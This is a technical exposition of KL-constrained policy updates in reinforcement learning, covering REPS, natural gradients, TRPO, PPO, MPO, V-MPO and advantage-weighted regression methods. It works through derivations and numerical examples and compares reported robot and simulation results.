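For every positive η, g(η) is an upper bound on the mean reward of any policy that respects the limit. The best such policy attains the lowest of these bounds, so the program finds η by minimising g. The slope of g is ε − KL(π_new‖π_old), which is zero exactly when the new policy uses up its whole allowance. (The slope formula printed in 2010 divides by η² in one place where it should divide by η. Peters, Mülling and Altun (2012) corrected this in a later version of *Relative Entropy Policy Search*.)

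In the three-answer example, η = 1 moved the policy by 0.297 nats. With the limit ε set to 0.297, the dual function is 1.21 at η = 0.5, 1.06 at η = 1 and 1.22 at η = 2. The minimum is at η = 1, and its value, 1.06, is the new policy's mean reward. Raising ε to 1.06 gives η = 0.5 and a mean reward of 1.59, while lowering it to 0.1 gives η = 1.67 and a mean reward of 0.82. Choosing ε therefore determines η. Above 2.30 nats the limit has no effect, because giving all the probability to the best answer moves the policy by only log(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats.

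### What ε means in practice

A limit of 1 nat means the same thing at any reward scale, unlike a temperature. For example, keeping 37 samples out of 100 at equal weight and discarding the rest moves the distribution by log(100/37), or about 1 nat. A limit of 0.5 nats corresponds to keeping about 61 samples, and a limit of 2 nats to keeping about 14. REPS spreads the weight more smoothly than this, but ε still sets how much of the batch the update effectively relies on.

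The program recomputes η for every batch, so the weights stay the same if all the rewards double or if every reward rises by 10. Peters and Schaal's adaptive temperature kept the weights the same when the rewards doubled, but not when they all rose by the same amount.

The practitioner still has to choose ε. Peters and colleagues write that larger values give bigger steps but excessively large ones can destroy the policy, and that the right value depends on the problem and the number of samples.

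The limit also applies to each update separately. Repeating the three-answer update with ε = 0.297, each time starting from the latest policy, raises the mean reward from 0.50 to 1.06, 1.64 and 1.98, while η falls from 1 to 0.88 and 0.32. In the fourth round, putting all the probability on the best answer moves the policy by less than 0.297 nats, so the update does this and exploration ends. This is harmless here because the rewards are exact, but on a robot the action that looks best may have earned its high reward by chance.

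The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence also matters. If the new policy gives any probability to an action that the old policy never took, the divergence is infinite. Dropping an action that the old policy took 10% of the time adds only log(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats. REPS therefore keeps the policy within the range of its data but only slows forgetting. Deisenroth, Neumann and Peters (2013), in *A Survey on Policy Search for Robotics*, defend this order because moving outside the old data could be dangerous for the robot. They add that the opposite order has no closed-form solution.

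### A value function from the same equation

In a task with many steps, a policy also affects which states the robot reaches. REPS therefore works with p(s,a), the probability of being in state s and taking action a, and limits its divergence from the observed distribution p_old(s,a), which Peters and colleagues write as q. It also requires the probability of being in a state to equal the probability of arriving in it, given the policy and how the world responds. Without this constraint, the optimiser could put all the probability on high-reward states, even if the robot cannot reach them.

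This adds one constraint per state, and each has its own multiplier, V(s). The same steps as before give

p_new(s,a) ∝ p_old(s,a) · exp( δ(s,a) / η ), with δ(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s)

where s′ is the next state. The dual function becomes

g(η,V) = ηε + η log Σ p_old(s,a) exp( δ(s,a) / η )

The multipliers act as a value function. An action gets a high weight if its reward plus the value of the next state exceeds the value of the current state, and this difference, δ, serves as the advantage. REPS finds η and V together by minimising g, which is convex, so a standard optimiser can find the minimum. Many other algorithms learn a value function separately, with its own error measure. When there are too many states to list, V is a weighted sum of state features. The arrival constraint then holds only for the average of each feature, and the quality of the solution depends heavily on which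 features are chosen.

Deisenroth and colleagues describe a simpler version for whole rollouts. The policy chooses all the movement's parameters at the start, as in PoWER with fixed noise, and the return replaces δ. If the task varies, as when the target of a dart throw changes, the policy also receives a description of the task, called the context. For a language model, the context is the prompt. Contexts must keep their natural frequencies, since otherwise the optimiser could raise the reward by making easy targets more common. Subtracting the multiplier V(s) from the return then accounts for what is achievable in each context, so a mediocre throw at an easy target does not outweigh an excellent throw at a hard one.

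The algorithm departs from the theory in two approximations. The first is that it usually computes the weight from a single sample of the next state's value, or of a rollout's return, where the theory uses the expected value. The exponential then favours risky actions, as it did in the earlier choice between a safe and a risky action. Deisenroth and colleagues saw no loss of performance from this in moderately random systems.

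A second problem comes from the refit. REPS weights the samples and then fits a parametric policy to them by weighted maximum likelihood. *Relative Entropy Policy Search* puts the limit on the weighted samples, and *Regret-Aware Black-Box Optimization with Natural Gradients, Trust-Regions and Entropy Control* (2022) points out that the fitted policy may exceed it. In the extreme case of a batch of two samples, putting nearly all the weight on one is a change of less than 0.69 nats from equal weights, but a bell curve fitted to those weights has almost no width and can be very far from the old policy.

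### Chains, a car and table tennis

Peters and colleagues first compared REPS with an ordinary policy gradient and a natural policy gradient on three small problems. The first problem has two states, and staying in state two gives a higher reward than staying in state one. The second is a chain of five states. One action always returns to the start and gives a reward of 2. The other moves along the chain and gives no reward until the last state, where it gives 10 every time. A policy that acts at random makes four forward moves in a row only one time in 16, so the small, certain reward dominates early batches. The third problem joins two chains at the start, one ending in a reward of 10 and the other in a reward of 5.

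They tuned both gradient methods for best performance, gave all three methods the same random starting policies and averaged 150 runs. The natural gradient beat the ordinary one on all three problems, and REPS beat both. They had made the double chain harder for methods that improve in small steps, to bring out the advantage of REPS, so the result on that problem is weaker evidence than the other two.

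Peters and colleagues compared REPS with SARSA on the mountain car problem, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. SARSA estimates the value of each action step by step and prefers actions with high estimates. With the same features, REPS learned significantly faster. They gave two reasons: SARSA's value estimates converge more slowly, and REPS multiplies the previous policy by the new weights, so evidence against a bad action builds up from round to round.

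The robot experiment simulated table tennis. The robot had a large set of motor primitives for different strokes, and a gating network chose and blended them for each incoming ball. REPS trained the gating network with a reward of 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. When the initial policy hit about 24% of balls, learning could stall early at about 39%. With a better initial policy, the hit rate reached up to about 59%.

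The stall at 39% is the premature convergence that REPS was meant to prevent. Limiting the step cannot produce good strokes that the initial policy hardly ever tries, and a reward of 1 or 0 scores a near miss the same as a wild one. Ball-in-a-cup had similarly depended on a good demonstration. Peters and colleagues ran no other algorithm on table tennis, so the result does not show whether the limit helped.

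They also left out the most informative comparison, with PoWER. They thought it unnecessary because REPS for whole rollouts seemed to them equivalent to PoWER. In their conclusion they are more cautious, writing that the relation to PoWER and RWR is "not yet fully understood". For a flexible policy, PoWER multiplies the old probability of a rollout by its return, while REPS multiplies it by exp(return/η), so the two agree if the returns given to PoWER have already been transformed by that exponential. They then differ only in how η is chosen, since a PoWER user sets it by hand and REPS derives it from ε. None of these experiments tests how much that difference matters.

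### Natural gradients, TRPO and PPO

The idea of limiting the change in behaviour came from policy gradients. An ordinary gradient step limits the change in the parameters. Kakade (2002) objected in *A Natural Policy Gradient* that this makes learning depend on their arbitrary units. Kakade instead measured the step with the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how strongly each small parameter change alters the action probabilities. The natural gradient is F⁻¹ times the ordinary one.

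One of Kakade's examples has two states, where staying put gives a reward of 1 in the first and 2 in the second. The policy initially spent 80% of its time in the first state. Because the ordinary gradient gives more weight to frequently visited states, it mainly made the policy more likely to stay there, and visits to the second state fell to about one in ten million. The natural gradient reached the best policy about ten million times sooner. It also worked far better than the ordinary gradient on Tetris.

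Bagnell and Schneider (2003), in *Covariant Policy Search*, derived a similar rule from the distance between distributions over whole paths. Peters and colleagues say a key insight for REPS is that limiting a step by F is approximately the same as limiting the KL divergence between the old and new path distributions. The approximation holds only for small steps, but REPS can take larger ones because it uses the KL divergence itself.

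In the three-answer problem, the two methods give the same policy. The ordinary gradient of the scores was −0.3, 0.15 and 0.15. Multiplying by F⁻¹ divides each entry by the answer's probability, which gives −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the advantages of the three answers. Adding these to the scores with a learning rate of 1 gives the same policy as exponential weighting at η = 1. In general, the matching learning rate is 1/η. Pajarinen, Thai and colleagues (2019), in *Compatible Natural Gradient Policy Search*, proved that natural gradients and KL limits are equivalent for a broader class of policies and a matching form of value function. They also showed that natural gradient updates can reduce a policy's randomness on the wrong schedule and make it settle too early, so their method separately limits how much randomness the policy loses.

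Schulman, Levine and colleagues brought KL limits to large neural networks in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO, 2015). They proved that a new policy's return is at least an estimate made from old data minus a penalty, C times the largest KL divergence in any state. Maximising this lower bound can never reduce the return. They note that this method is in the same family as EM, whose lower bound Dayan and Hinton had used for the same purpose. But C is 4γA/(1−γ)², where A is the largest advantage and γ is the discount applied to later rewards. At γ = 0.99, C is about 40,000 times A, so the steps would be tiny. TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a limit on the average KL divergence, which still restricts how far the policy moves but gives up the strict guarantee.

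Schulman and colleagues list REPS among earlier updates similar to TRPO. Unlike the limit in REPS, TRPO's limit covers the actions in each visited state but not the distribution of states, and it uses the KL divergence in the opposite order, KL(π_old‖π_new). TRPO also optimises the network's parameters directly under the limit, so it needs no table of weights or separate refit. With policies of tens of thousands of parameters, it learned to swim, hop and walk in simulation and to play Atari games from screen images.

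PPO, the algorithm that Ziegler and colleagues used for language models, simplified this further. One version in the PPO paper subtracts β times the KL divergence from the objective. After each update, it halves β if the policy moved much less than a target distance and doubles β if it moved much more. β has the same role as η in REPS, but PPO adjusts it by trial and error instead of solving for it. Schulman and colleagues found that this version did worse than clipping the importance weights, which became the standard form. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) describes clipping as a heuristic for restraining updates, used in place of a KL penalty towards π_old. If the divergence is taken in the same order as in REPS, the exact solution to the penalised problem reweights π_old by the exponentiated advantages, with η = β.

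### How robotics ranked the methods

By 2013, robotics had several algorithms that fit a policy to weighted samples, and Deisenroth and colleagues recommended REPS as the way to update a policy. They considered limiting how much the policy changes in each update the key to fast and stable learning. Natural gradient methods have such a limit but need a learning rate. PoWER, which is based on EM, needs no learning rate, but EM-based methods typically do not stay close to their data and can converge too early. REPS combines the limit with the weighted refit. It also computes the temperature automatically, whereas the user must choose it in PoWER, and PI², a related method from control theory, uses a rule of thumb.

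Peters was an author of both REPS and the survey, and its argument rests more on the methods' properties than on direct comparisons. Only one of the six robot applications in the survey used a form of REPS. In it, a robot had to hit a ball on a string so that it wound around a pole in either direction. A single bell curve fitted to both kinds of success would average them into a bad stroke. The hierarchical version of REPS fits several curves and keeps them apart, and it learned both solutions, with 29 parameters, in 300 rollouts.

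The survey also says that PoWER and PI² might do better when rewards arrive at every step, because they use that information and the rollout version of REPS does not. It puts the practical limit at around a hundred parameters for all methods that learn directly from trials on a robot, since each rollout takes time and wears down the robot.

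## MPO and the move to deep networks

REPS did not carry over easily to neural networks. *V-MPO* (Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) mentions earlier attempts that performed very poorly and tended to get stuck in local optima. By 2018, researchers who trained deep networks to control simulated bodies mostly chose between two kinds of algorithm. TRPO and PPO were robust but needed a great many samples, because they learn only from fresh ones. Methods such as DDPG, which learn a Q-function from stored experience and follow its gradient, need far fewer samples but are hard to tune. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced MPO, a DeepMind algorithm that used a weighted refit to try to get the advantages of both.

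### Assuming success

Reinforcement learning is normally framed as finding the actions that will bring the most reward. Abdolmaleki and colleagues instead assumed that the policy had succeeded and inferred which actions it had probably taken. They let the probability of success grow with exp(return/η), though they write α for η here. Bayes' rule then gives the same exponential weights as in REPS, which had derived them from a limit on the size of each policy update.

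Up to a constant, any distribution q over rollouts gives a lower bound:

log p(success) ≥ E_q[return] / η − KL(q‖π)

The E-step raises the bound by changing q, and the M-step raises it by changing the policy π, as in Dayan and Hinton's proof. Abdolmaleki and colleagues proved that the bound never falls from round to round, but only for exact values and small enough steps in the M-step. Dayan and Hinton's guarantee allowed steps of any size.

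### One round of MPO

In practice, MPO weights single actions and not whole rollouts:

1. Run the current policy and add its experience to a replay buffer, a store that also holds experience from older policies.
2. Train a network on the buffer to estimate Q(s,a) for the current policy. A method called Retrace corrects for the older policies with importance weights, capped at 1.
3. Draw states from the buffer and sample several new actions in each from π_old. The Q-network estimates their values, so nobody has to try them out.
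4. Give each action the weight exp(Q/η), divided by the sum of these weights in its state.
5. Fit the policy network to the weighted actions by maximum likelihood, with a limit on how far the network may move.

The temperature comes from a dual function like that of REPS:

g(η) = ηε + η · average over states of log( average over actions of exp(Q(s,a)/η) )

MPO takes gradient steps on η alongside those on the networks, rather than minimising g completely for each batch. The limit ε was 0.1 nats in all the experiments. Suppose the policy is a bell curve centred on 0, and in one state it samples the actions −1, 0 and 1, with Q-values of 1, 2 and 3. This limit then gives η = 1.76 and weights of 0.17, 0.30 and 0.53.

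If the Q-network is accurate, using Q also removes the bias of exponential weights towards gambles, because Q is an average over outcomes. In the earlier example, the weights at η = 1 are 2.7 for the safe action and 2.5 for the risky one, so the refit shifts probability towards the safe action.

A robot needs the Q-network because it cannot return to exactly the same state twenty times to try twenty actions. A language model can answer the same prompt twenty times, and a reward model can score every answer, so the comparison in step 4 needs no Q-function.

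### Why the network has its own limit

The limit ε applies to the weights. As with REPS, a policy fitted to those weights can move much further than ε, and a neural network adds to the problem because it also changes its behaviour in places where there were no samples. MPO therefore limits the network as well:

maximise Σ w_i log π_new(a_i|s_i), subject to KL(π_old‖π_new) ≤ ε_π on average over the states

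This limit also explains the algorithm's name. A maximum a posteriori estimate is a maximum likelihood estimate with a prior over the parameters. In MPO, the prior is a Gaussian centred on the old parameters, with its shape set by the Fisher matrix of the natural gradient. For small changes, it amounts to a penalty on KL(π_old‖π_new).

The limit also protects against errors in Q. In the follow-up paper, *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration*, Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) first tested the policy update on simple mathematical functions, where they knew Q exactly. There they let the mean action move by up to 5 nats per round, which is practically no limit. With a learned Q-network, they allowed 0.0005 nats. When they removed the limits on the network in a task where a humanoid has to stand up, learning became unstable and ended at a considerably lower score.

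### Separate limits for the mean and the spread

MPO's policy for continuous actions is a bell curve whose mean and covariance both come from the network. The mean is the action it favours, and the covariance sets how widely it explores. A single KL limit would let the policy spend its whole allowance on reducing exploration. Abdolmaleki and colleagues therefore split the divergence in two. For one joint, with standard deviation σ, the parts are

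mean: (μ_new − μ_old)² / 2σ_old²

spread: ½ [ σ_old²/σ_new² − 1 + log( σ_new²/σ_old² ) ]

The MPO paper sets the limits to 0.1 for the mean and 0.0001 for the covariance, though its appendix swaps the two labels. With a single joint, the mean can then move by 0.45 standard deviations in a round, while the standard deviation can change by only about 1%. Halving the exploration noise therefore takes at least 70 rounds.

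This slows the loss of exploration but doesn't remove its cause. Maximum likelihood computes the new variance around the new mean, which has already moved towards the good samples. In the example with three actions, the unweighted variance is 0.67. The weighted fit moves the mean to 0.36 and reduces the variance to 0.57, even though the best action was at the edge of the range and the policy should explore further out.

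The follow-up paper fits the mean and covariance separately, holding each at its old value while updating the other. In the example, the variance measured around the old mean rises to 0.70. On a simple quadratic function, the ordinary fit reduced the noise at every step and stopped before reaching the best action, even with a KL limit and more noise at the start. The separate fit increased the noise until the policy reached the best action, then reduced it.

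### Differences from REPS, TRPO and PPO

REPS reweights states and actions together, usually with one tried action per visited state. MPO uses the states from the buffer unchanged and reweights only the actions within each state. It samples many actions per state, which makes the estimates less noisy without further interaction with the environment. However, the E-step evaluates one improved action followed by a return to the old policy, so it does not account for how a new policy would change later behaviour. Unlike MPO, REPS does not limit the final fit.

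TRPO and PPO have no separate fitting step, and Abdolmaleki and colleagues describe them as an E-step without an explicit M-step. MPO limits the weights with KL(q‖π_old), which has the same order as in REPS, but limits the network with a KL divergence in the opposite order, as TRPO and PPO do. Song and colleagues call that choice empirical, since the two orders are nearly equal for small steps.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues also ran a version of MPO that improves a network directly, as TRPO does. Its final scores were only slightly lower, but it learned more slowly because it needed a stricter limit.

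### Results on simulated bodies

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested MPO mainly on 18 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, whose simulated bodies include a pendulum, a swimmer and a humanoid. They used the same optimisation settings for every task and ran each one ten times. MPO learned all the tasks, reaching its best performance after fewer than 1,000 rollouts (about a million steps) on average. On several tasks, PPO took ten times as long. In an obstacle course for a two-legged walker, MPO needed about 70,000 rollouts to match PPO's performance after roughly a million.

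These figures measure experience, not computing time. Much of the advantage comes from reusing stored data, which any method with a Q-function can do. A policy gradient method with the same Q-function and several actions per state also performed well, but only when its bonus for randomness was tuned separately for each task. MPO's stability across tasks is therefore better evidence for its update rule than its lead over PPO is.

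MPO also played five Atari games with unchanged KL limits. It matched the best of the other programs at Pong, with 20.9 points, but scored less than half as much as the best program at Breakout (360 against 748) and Q*bert (10,317 against 23,784).

The introduction to the MPO paper mentions a humanoid with 56 joints, but the paper reports results only for smaller bodies, including a humanoid with 22 joints. Results for the larger body appear in the follow-up, which covers 31 tasks with one set of hyperparameters and 20 sampled actions per state. Its method taught the 56-joint humanoid to stand more reliably and with a higher score than DDPG or SVG, another method that follows the gradient of Q. On the easier bodies, the three methods performed about equally. The follow-up's method also learned three obstacle courses on a single workstation, where earlier work had used 32 to 128 machines or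 processes to gather data.

In the same paper, Abdolmaleki and colleagues replaced the exponential weights with weights based only on each action's rank among the 20 and saw no noticeable difference. The exact shape of the weighting function may matter less than its derivations suggest, at least when other limits keep the steps small. They still recommended exponential weights because the dual function then sets the temperature.

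### Two directions of projection

A weighted refit approximates a target distribution q with a policy π by minimising KL(q‖π), which robotics papers call the moment projection, or M-projection. Minimising KL(π‖q) instead is the information projection, or I-projection. Both projections give the same answer if the policy can represent q exactly. *Variational Inference for Policy Search in Changing Situations* (Neumann, 2011) showed how their results differ when it cannot.

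Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left, with a command near −1, or on the right, with a command near 1. The target has two narrow peaks, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the policy is a single bell curve. The M-projection has to give some probability to every good command, so it centres the curve on 0, where the obstacle is, with a standard deviation of about 1. Only about one command in five then lands within 0.2 of a peak. The I-projection avoids commands that have almost no probability under the target, so it covers only one peak.

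Reward-weighted regression and PoWER both use the M-projection. Neumann calls such policies "reward-attracted", because they are fitted to everything that earned a high reward and neglect the information in failures. The I-projection gives a "cost-averse" policy. Neumann compared the two within one algorithm, changing only the projection. In the first task, a cannon had to hit a target at varying distances in varying wind, and several combinations of angle and speed could hit the same target. The median miss was 0.08 metres with the I-projection and 0.26 with the M-projection. In the second, a simulated two-link robot had to keep its balance after pushes of different strengths. The I-projection again did better, with a final score of −51.2 against −62.1.

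The I-projection can settle on the worse of two peaks, although Neumann did not see this happen. It also has no closed-form solution, whereas the M-projection is a weighted average. One balancing run took 90 minutes with a simplified covariance and ten hours with the full one.

For a neural network, both directions need gradient descent anyway, so this difference in cost largely disappears. Song and colleagues show what the I-projection then becomes. With the exponentially weighted policy as the target,

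KL(π‖q) = KL(π‖π_old) − E_π[advantage] / η + log Z

The last term does not depend on π, so minimising the whole expression means maximising the expected advantage minus η times KL(π‖π_old). A weighted refit and a policy gradient with this penalty can therefore have the same target distribution and differ only in the order of the arguments in the KL divergence they minimise. One version of PPO uses a similar penalty with the arguments reversed, KL(π_old‖π).

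*Co-Adaptation of Algorithmic and Implementational Innovations in Inference-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Furuta, Kozuno and colleagues, 2021) divides the algorithms into two groups. RWR, PoWER, REPS and MPO use EM, while TRPO, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC) minimise the KL divergence directly. SAC uses a Q-function like MPO but compares the policy with a fixed uniform distribution. Furuta and colleagues point out that a policy kept close to a fixed distribution converges to a compromise between reward and closeness, whereas EM replaces π_old every round and, in the exact case, converges to the policy with the highest reward.

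They also reran MPO and SAC on six simulated bodies, with ten runs of each. SAC scored higher on most of them, including the humanoid (8,081 to 5,709), but MPO scored higher on a four-legged "ant" (6,584 to 5,532). The MPO follow-up had claimed considerably better final scores than SAC on the humanoid, but it compared its own runs with published SAC results and used a more elaborate method of learning Q.

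Some of the differences came from implementation choices rather than from either derivation. MPO's code includes layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. When Furuta and colleagues removed it, MPO's score on the ant task fell to 2,135. When they added it to SAC, SAC's score rose to 7,349, above MPO's. MPO was also much more sensitive to network size, and it failed completely on the cheetah running task with the network that suited SAC. Benchmarks like these are therefore weak evidence about which direction of projection is better.

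### V-MPO

Song and colleagues wanted a version of MPO for large networks that learn many tasks at once. V-MPO drops the Q-function and the replay buffer and learns only V(s), one number per state. It estimates each action's advantage by adding the rewards of the next few dozen steps to the value of the state reached, then subtracting V(s). Each state again has only one action, so V-MPO sets the weights by comparing actions across the whole batch, as REPS does. Because the advantage estimates use actual rewards, they are again partly affected by luck.

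V-MPO then discards the half of the batch with the lower advantages and gives the rest the usual weights, exp(advantage/η). Song and colleagues found that this improved learning substantially. A tight limit on the weights requires a high temperature η, which leaves bad actions with a lot of weight. With advantages of 2, 1, −1 and −2 and η = 5, the two bad actions would hold 35% of the total weight if they were kept. Kober and Peters had similarly kept only the best rollouts in PoWER. The discarded actions no longer influence the weighted fit, a drawback that Abdolmaleki addressed in later work on negative feedback. The limit on the network still covers every state in the batch.

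The network can output either a bell curve over actions or a separate probability for each action in a list. Separate probabilities let it favour two incompatible good actions without averaging them. On Atari, a single V-MPO network learned all 57 games and reached a median score above human level after about 4 billion frames. Song and colleagues tried 24 settings, and every one beat the best run of IMPALA, a policy gradient method with settings tuned by an evolutionary search during training. V-MPO had the higher final score in 41 games and IMPALA in 13. Both scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge and Venture, where a player must explore for a long time before earning any points.

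On DMLab-30, a set of first-person 3D levels, a single V-MPO network trained on 10 billion frames in total matched R2D2, a method based on Q-values that had used 10 billion frames per level. For individual Atari games, Song and colleagues replaced the network's recurrent memory with a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. This version of V-MPO reached the maximum score of 864 in every game of Breakout and scored nearly 300,000 points in Ms. Pac-Man. The same learning rate worked in all the experiments, and Song and colleagues attribute this to the KL limits. None of the experiments needed importance weights or a bonus for randomness.

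V-MPO is simpler than MPO but needs more data. On the 22-joint humanoid, it ended with a higher score but used far more samples. In the hardest control task, a 56-joint humanoid had to run at 4 metres per second and jump over gaps, using only a camera to see the course. Earlier agents had managed this only by combining movements they had already learned. V-MPO learned the task from scratch, but it learned poorly when Song and colleagues removed the limit on the network.

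## Advantage-weighted regression and learning from stored data

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) appeared in the same year as V-MPO but, unlike V-MPO, kept the replay buffer and dropped the computed temperature. Peng and colleagues wanted an algorithm that could reuse old data and was built only from standard supervised learning steps. Each round of AWR fits one network to predict the return from each state. It then fits the policy to stored actions, giving more weight to those whose returns exceeded the prediction.

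### From expected improvement to a weighted fit

The derivation starts with the gain of a new policy π over π_old, the policy that produced the samples (μ in the AWR paper):

J(π) − J(π_old) = E_π[ Σ_t A(s_t, a_t) ]

The advantage A compares each action with π_old's average, so the gain is the total advantage that the new policy collects along its own path. Nobody can compute this before running π, because it depends on the states that π will visit. Peng and colleagues therefore substitute the states in the old samples, an approximation that TRPO also uses. It holds only while the two policies stay close, so they require KL(π‖π_old), averaged over those states, to be at most ε. Lagrange multipliers then give the same kind of solution as in REPS:

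π*(a|s) = π_old(a|s) · exp( A(s,a) / η ) / Z(s)

The last step fits the policy network to π* by minimising KL(π*‖π), again averaged over the states. This is the same as maximising

Σ_s d(s) · 1/Z(s) · Σ_a π_old(a|s) · exp( A(s,a) / η ) · log π(a|s)

where d(s) is the frequency of state s in the data. The samples already occur with the frequencies d and π_old, so each one should get the weight exp(A/η)/Z(s). AWR uses exp(A/η). In the paper's appendix, Z(s) appears in one line of the derivation and is missing from the next.

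### What the missing constant changes

Leaving out Z(s) changes how much each state counts in the fit, but not which actions the policy should prefer in that state, because Z(s) is the same for all of them. Suppose two actions are equally likely in each of two states, with advantages of ±0.1 in the first state and ±2 in the second. At η = 1, Z is 1.005 in the first state and 3.76 in the second, so without dividing by Z, the second state counts nearly four times as much as the first. At η = 0.5, it counts about 27 times as much.

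A network flexible enough to fit both states exactly learns the same policy either way. A more limited network is less accurate in states where the choice of action hardly matters, which may even help. But errors in the estimated advantages also increase Z, so states with noisy estimates also get more weight.

REPS avoids this problem because it reweights states and actions together, so its normalising constant is a single number for the whole batch. V-MPO also normalises over the batch. The weights that AWR uses in practice fit the derivations of REPS and V-MPO better than they fit AWR's own derivation.

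Subtracting V(s) already does part of the normalising. If the weights were exp(Q/η) with η = 1, a state worth 12 would count 7.4 times as much as a state worth 10 with the same spread of advantages. In *Critic Regularized Regression*, Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020) call the subtraction an implicit, approximate normalisation for each state. Štrupl and colleagues describe a similar imbalance in RWR with plain returns as weights, where a limited policy's errors matter more in states with high values.

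According to appliedAI, the disappearance of Z is a small mistake, which the AWR authors acknowledged privately. Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *AWAC*, defended leaving it out. They argued that stored data never contain states in the proportions that the new policy will meet anyway, so preserving those proportions has little value, while a poor estimate of Z adds noise. They also tested this on three tasks for a simulated five-fingered hand:

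| Task | Success with estimated Z | Success without Z |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | 84% | 98% |
| Opening a door | 0% | 95% |
| Moving a ball to a target | 0% | 54% |

The test supports their point about noise but provides little evidence about the exact constant, because they estimated Z from only ten actions per state and drew those actions from the current policy. In the derivation, the actions come from the policy that generated the data.

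### Buffer, temperature and cap

AWR stores the latest 50,000 samples. Each round adds about 2,000, so the buffer holds samples from about two dozen successive policies, and π_old in the derivation becomes their mixture. The update needs no importance weights because it compares the new policy with the mixture that produced the data. The drawback is that the value network also estimates the mixture's returns, so an action can get a high weight for outperforming older policies that the current policy already outperforms.

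The other two choices are a fixed temperature, η = 0.05, and a cap of 20 on the weights. At this temperature, an advantage of 0.15 reaches the cap, and an advantage of −0.15 gets a weight of 0.05. If advantages are usually much larger in magnitude than this, AWR comes close to keeping or discarding each action instead of weighting actions smoothly.

Fixing η also removes the control over step size that REPS had added. In the three-answer example at η = 1, doubling every reward increases the step from 0.30 to 1.06 nats. With η fixed, the weights become more equal as the policy improves, which Peters and Schaal's adaptive temperature was meant to prevent.

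Grigsby and Qi (2021), in *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, show how much the choice of temperature and advantage scaling can matter. They tried nine combinations of the two on three simulated robots. One combination, with η = 0.1, scored highest of the nine on the walker (4,509) and lowest on the hopper (26).

Nair and colleagues also set η manually, to 0.3 for the hand tasks and 1 for simulated walking and running. They wrote that adapting it would require access to the policy that generated the data. That is true if the limit applies separately in each state, but REPS and V-MPO had computed η for a pooled batch from samples alone.

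### Results and ablations

Peng and colleagues compared AWR with other methods on standard simulated bodies. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, AWR scored 9,136, against 1,400 for RWR, 4,920 for PPO and 9,297 for SAC, the leading off-policy method. On the humanoid, it scored 4,996, against 695 for PPO and 8,048 for SAC. AWR's final scores were generally comparable to those of the off-policy methods, but it needed more samples to reach them. It also did about as well as PPO, or better, at training a simulated humanoid and dog to copy recorded movements.

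The ablations help explain the large gap between AWR and RWR. Performance dropped noticeably when Peng and colleagues used only samples from the latest policy, and also when they removed the baseline V(s), which makes the weights the same as RWR's. Estimating returns from observed rewards alone, without the value network, did little harm on most tasks.

Small buffers made learning unstable, possibly because the networks overfitted. Large buffers made it steadier but slower, because old data keep the mixture, and therefore the policy tied to it, from changing quickly. With η fixed, the buffer helps limit the size of each policy step.

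### Why the form suits a fixed dataset

Conference reviewers rejected AWR. Researchers later tried it on language models, but its update has had a lasting use in offline reinforcement learning, where the program has only a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot try anything new.

Methods that learn a Q-function often fail when the dataset is fixed. They train Q(s,a) towards the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, and that estimate depends on the action a′ that the current policy would take there. If the data contain nothing like a′, its value is a guess. The policy then moves towards actions whose values are overestimated, and the errors spread to earlier states. In ordinary training, the program would try these actions and use the resulting rewards to correct its estimates, but it can't do this with a fixed dataset.

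AWR avoids this because both of its regression steps use only recorded actions. Peng and colleagues ran it unchanged on fixed datasets, and its policies generally matched or outperformed the ones that had collected the data.

The direction of the projection matters here too. Minimising KL(π*‖π) needs only samples from the data, whereas minimising KL(π‖π*) requires a trained model of the policy that produced the data, to estimate how likely that policy was to choose a given action. Nair and colleagues found that such models became less accurate when new experience was added to the stored data, and that a method relying on one improved only slowly.

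### AWAC and CRR

AWAC, Nair and colleagues' algorithm, first learns from stored data and then continues learning on the robot with the same update. It keeps AWR's weighted fit but takes the advantages from a Q-function for the current policy, because learning from observed returns was too slow. On the half-cheetah task, with the same prior data, off-policy methods with a Q-function learned about ten times as fast as AWR and similar methods.

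The data for the simulated hand were 25 human demonstrations per task and 500 rollouts from a policy that imitated them. The reward depended only on whether the hand had completed the task. AWAC learned to turn the pen with the equivalent of 20 minutes of further practice. AWR and the other methods largely failed at the door and the ball in the time allowed. AWAC also improved steadily on three physical robots, though Nair and colleagues had time to compare it with only three alternatives there.

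The name "advantage-weighted regression" first appeared in 2008, in Neumann and Peters's *Fitted Q-iteration by Advantage Weighted Regression*, and the method already used a learned Q-function. Neumann and Peters wanted to improve a policy over continuous actions with less computation, since searching for the action with the highest Q takes a lot of it and can make learning unstable. They showed that a softer preference for good actions turns the search into an advantage-weighted regression. Peng and colleagues credit them.

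Critic regularized regression (CRR), from Wang and colleagues, appeared at about the same time as AWAC, and its policy update is equivalent to AWAC's when it uses exponential weights. Wang and colleagues use a choice between two levers to explain why they went back to a Q-function. The first lever gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal chance, the second always gives 0.9, and two thirds of the recorded pulls are of the first. AWR uses observed returns, so the pulls that happened to give 1 get the largest weights, and the learned policy makes the first lever more likely at every temperature η. With an accurate Q-function, the policy makes the second lever more likely once η is below about 0.58. Luck in the observed returns is a bigger problem in tasks with many steps.

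AWAC and CRR are less protected than AWR against errors in the estimated value of actions outside the data. Both train Q using actions sampled from the current policy, so they rely on the weighted fit to keep those actions close to the data. This worked well in CRR's tests. On a simulated running humanoid, CRR with exponential weights scored 586, compared with 382 for plain imitation and 1 for D4PG, which has the same kind of Q-function but updates its policy by following that function's gradient.

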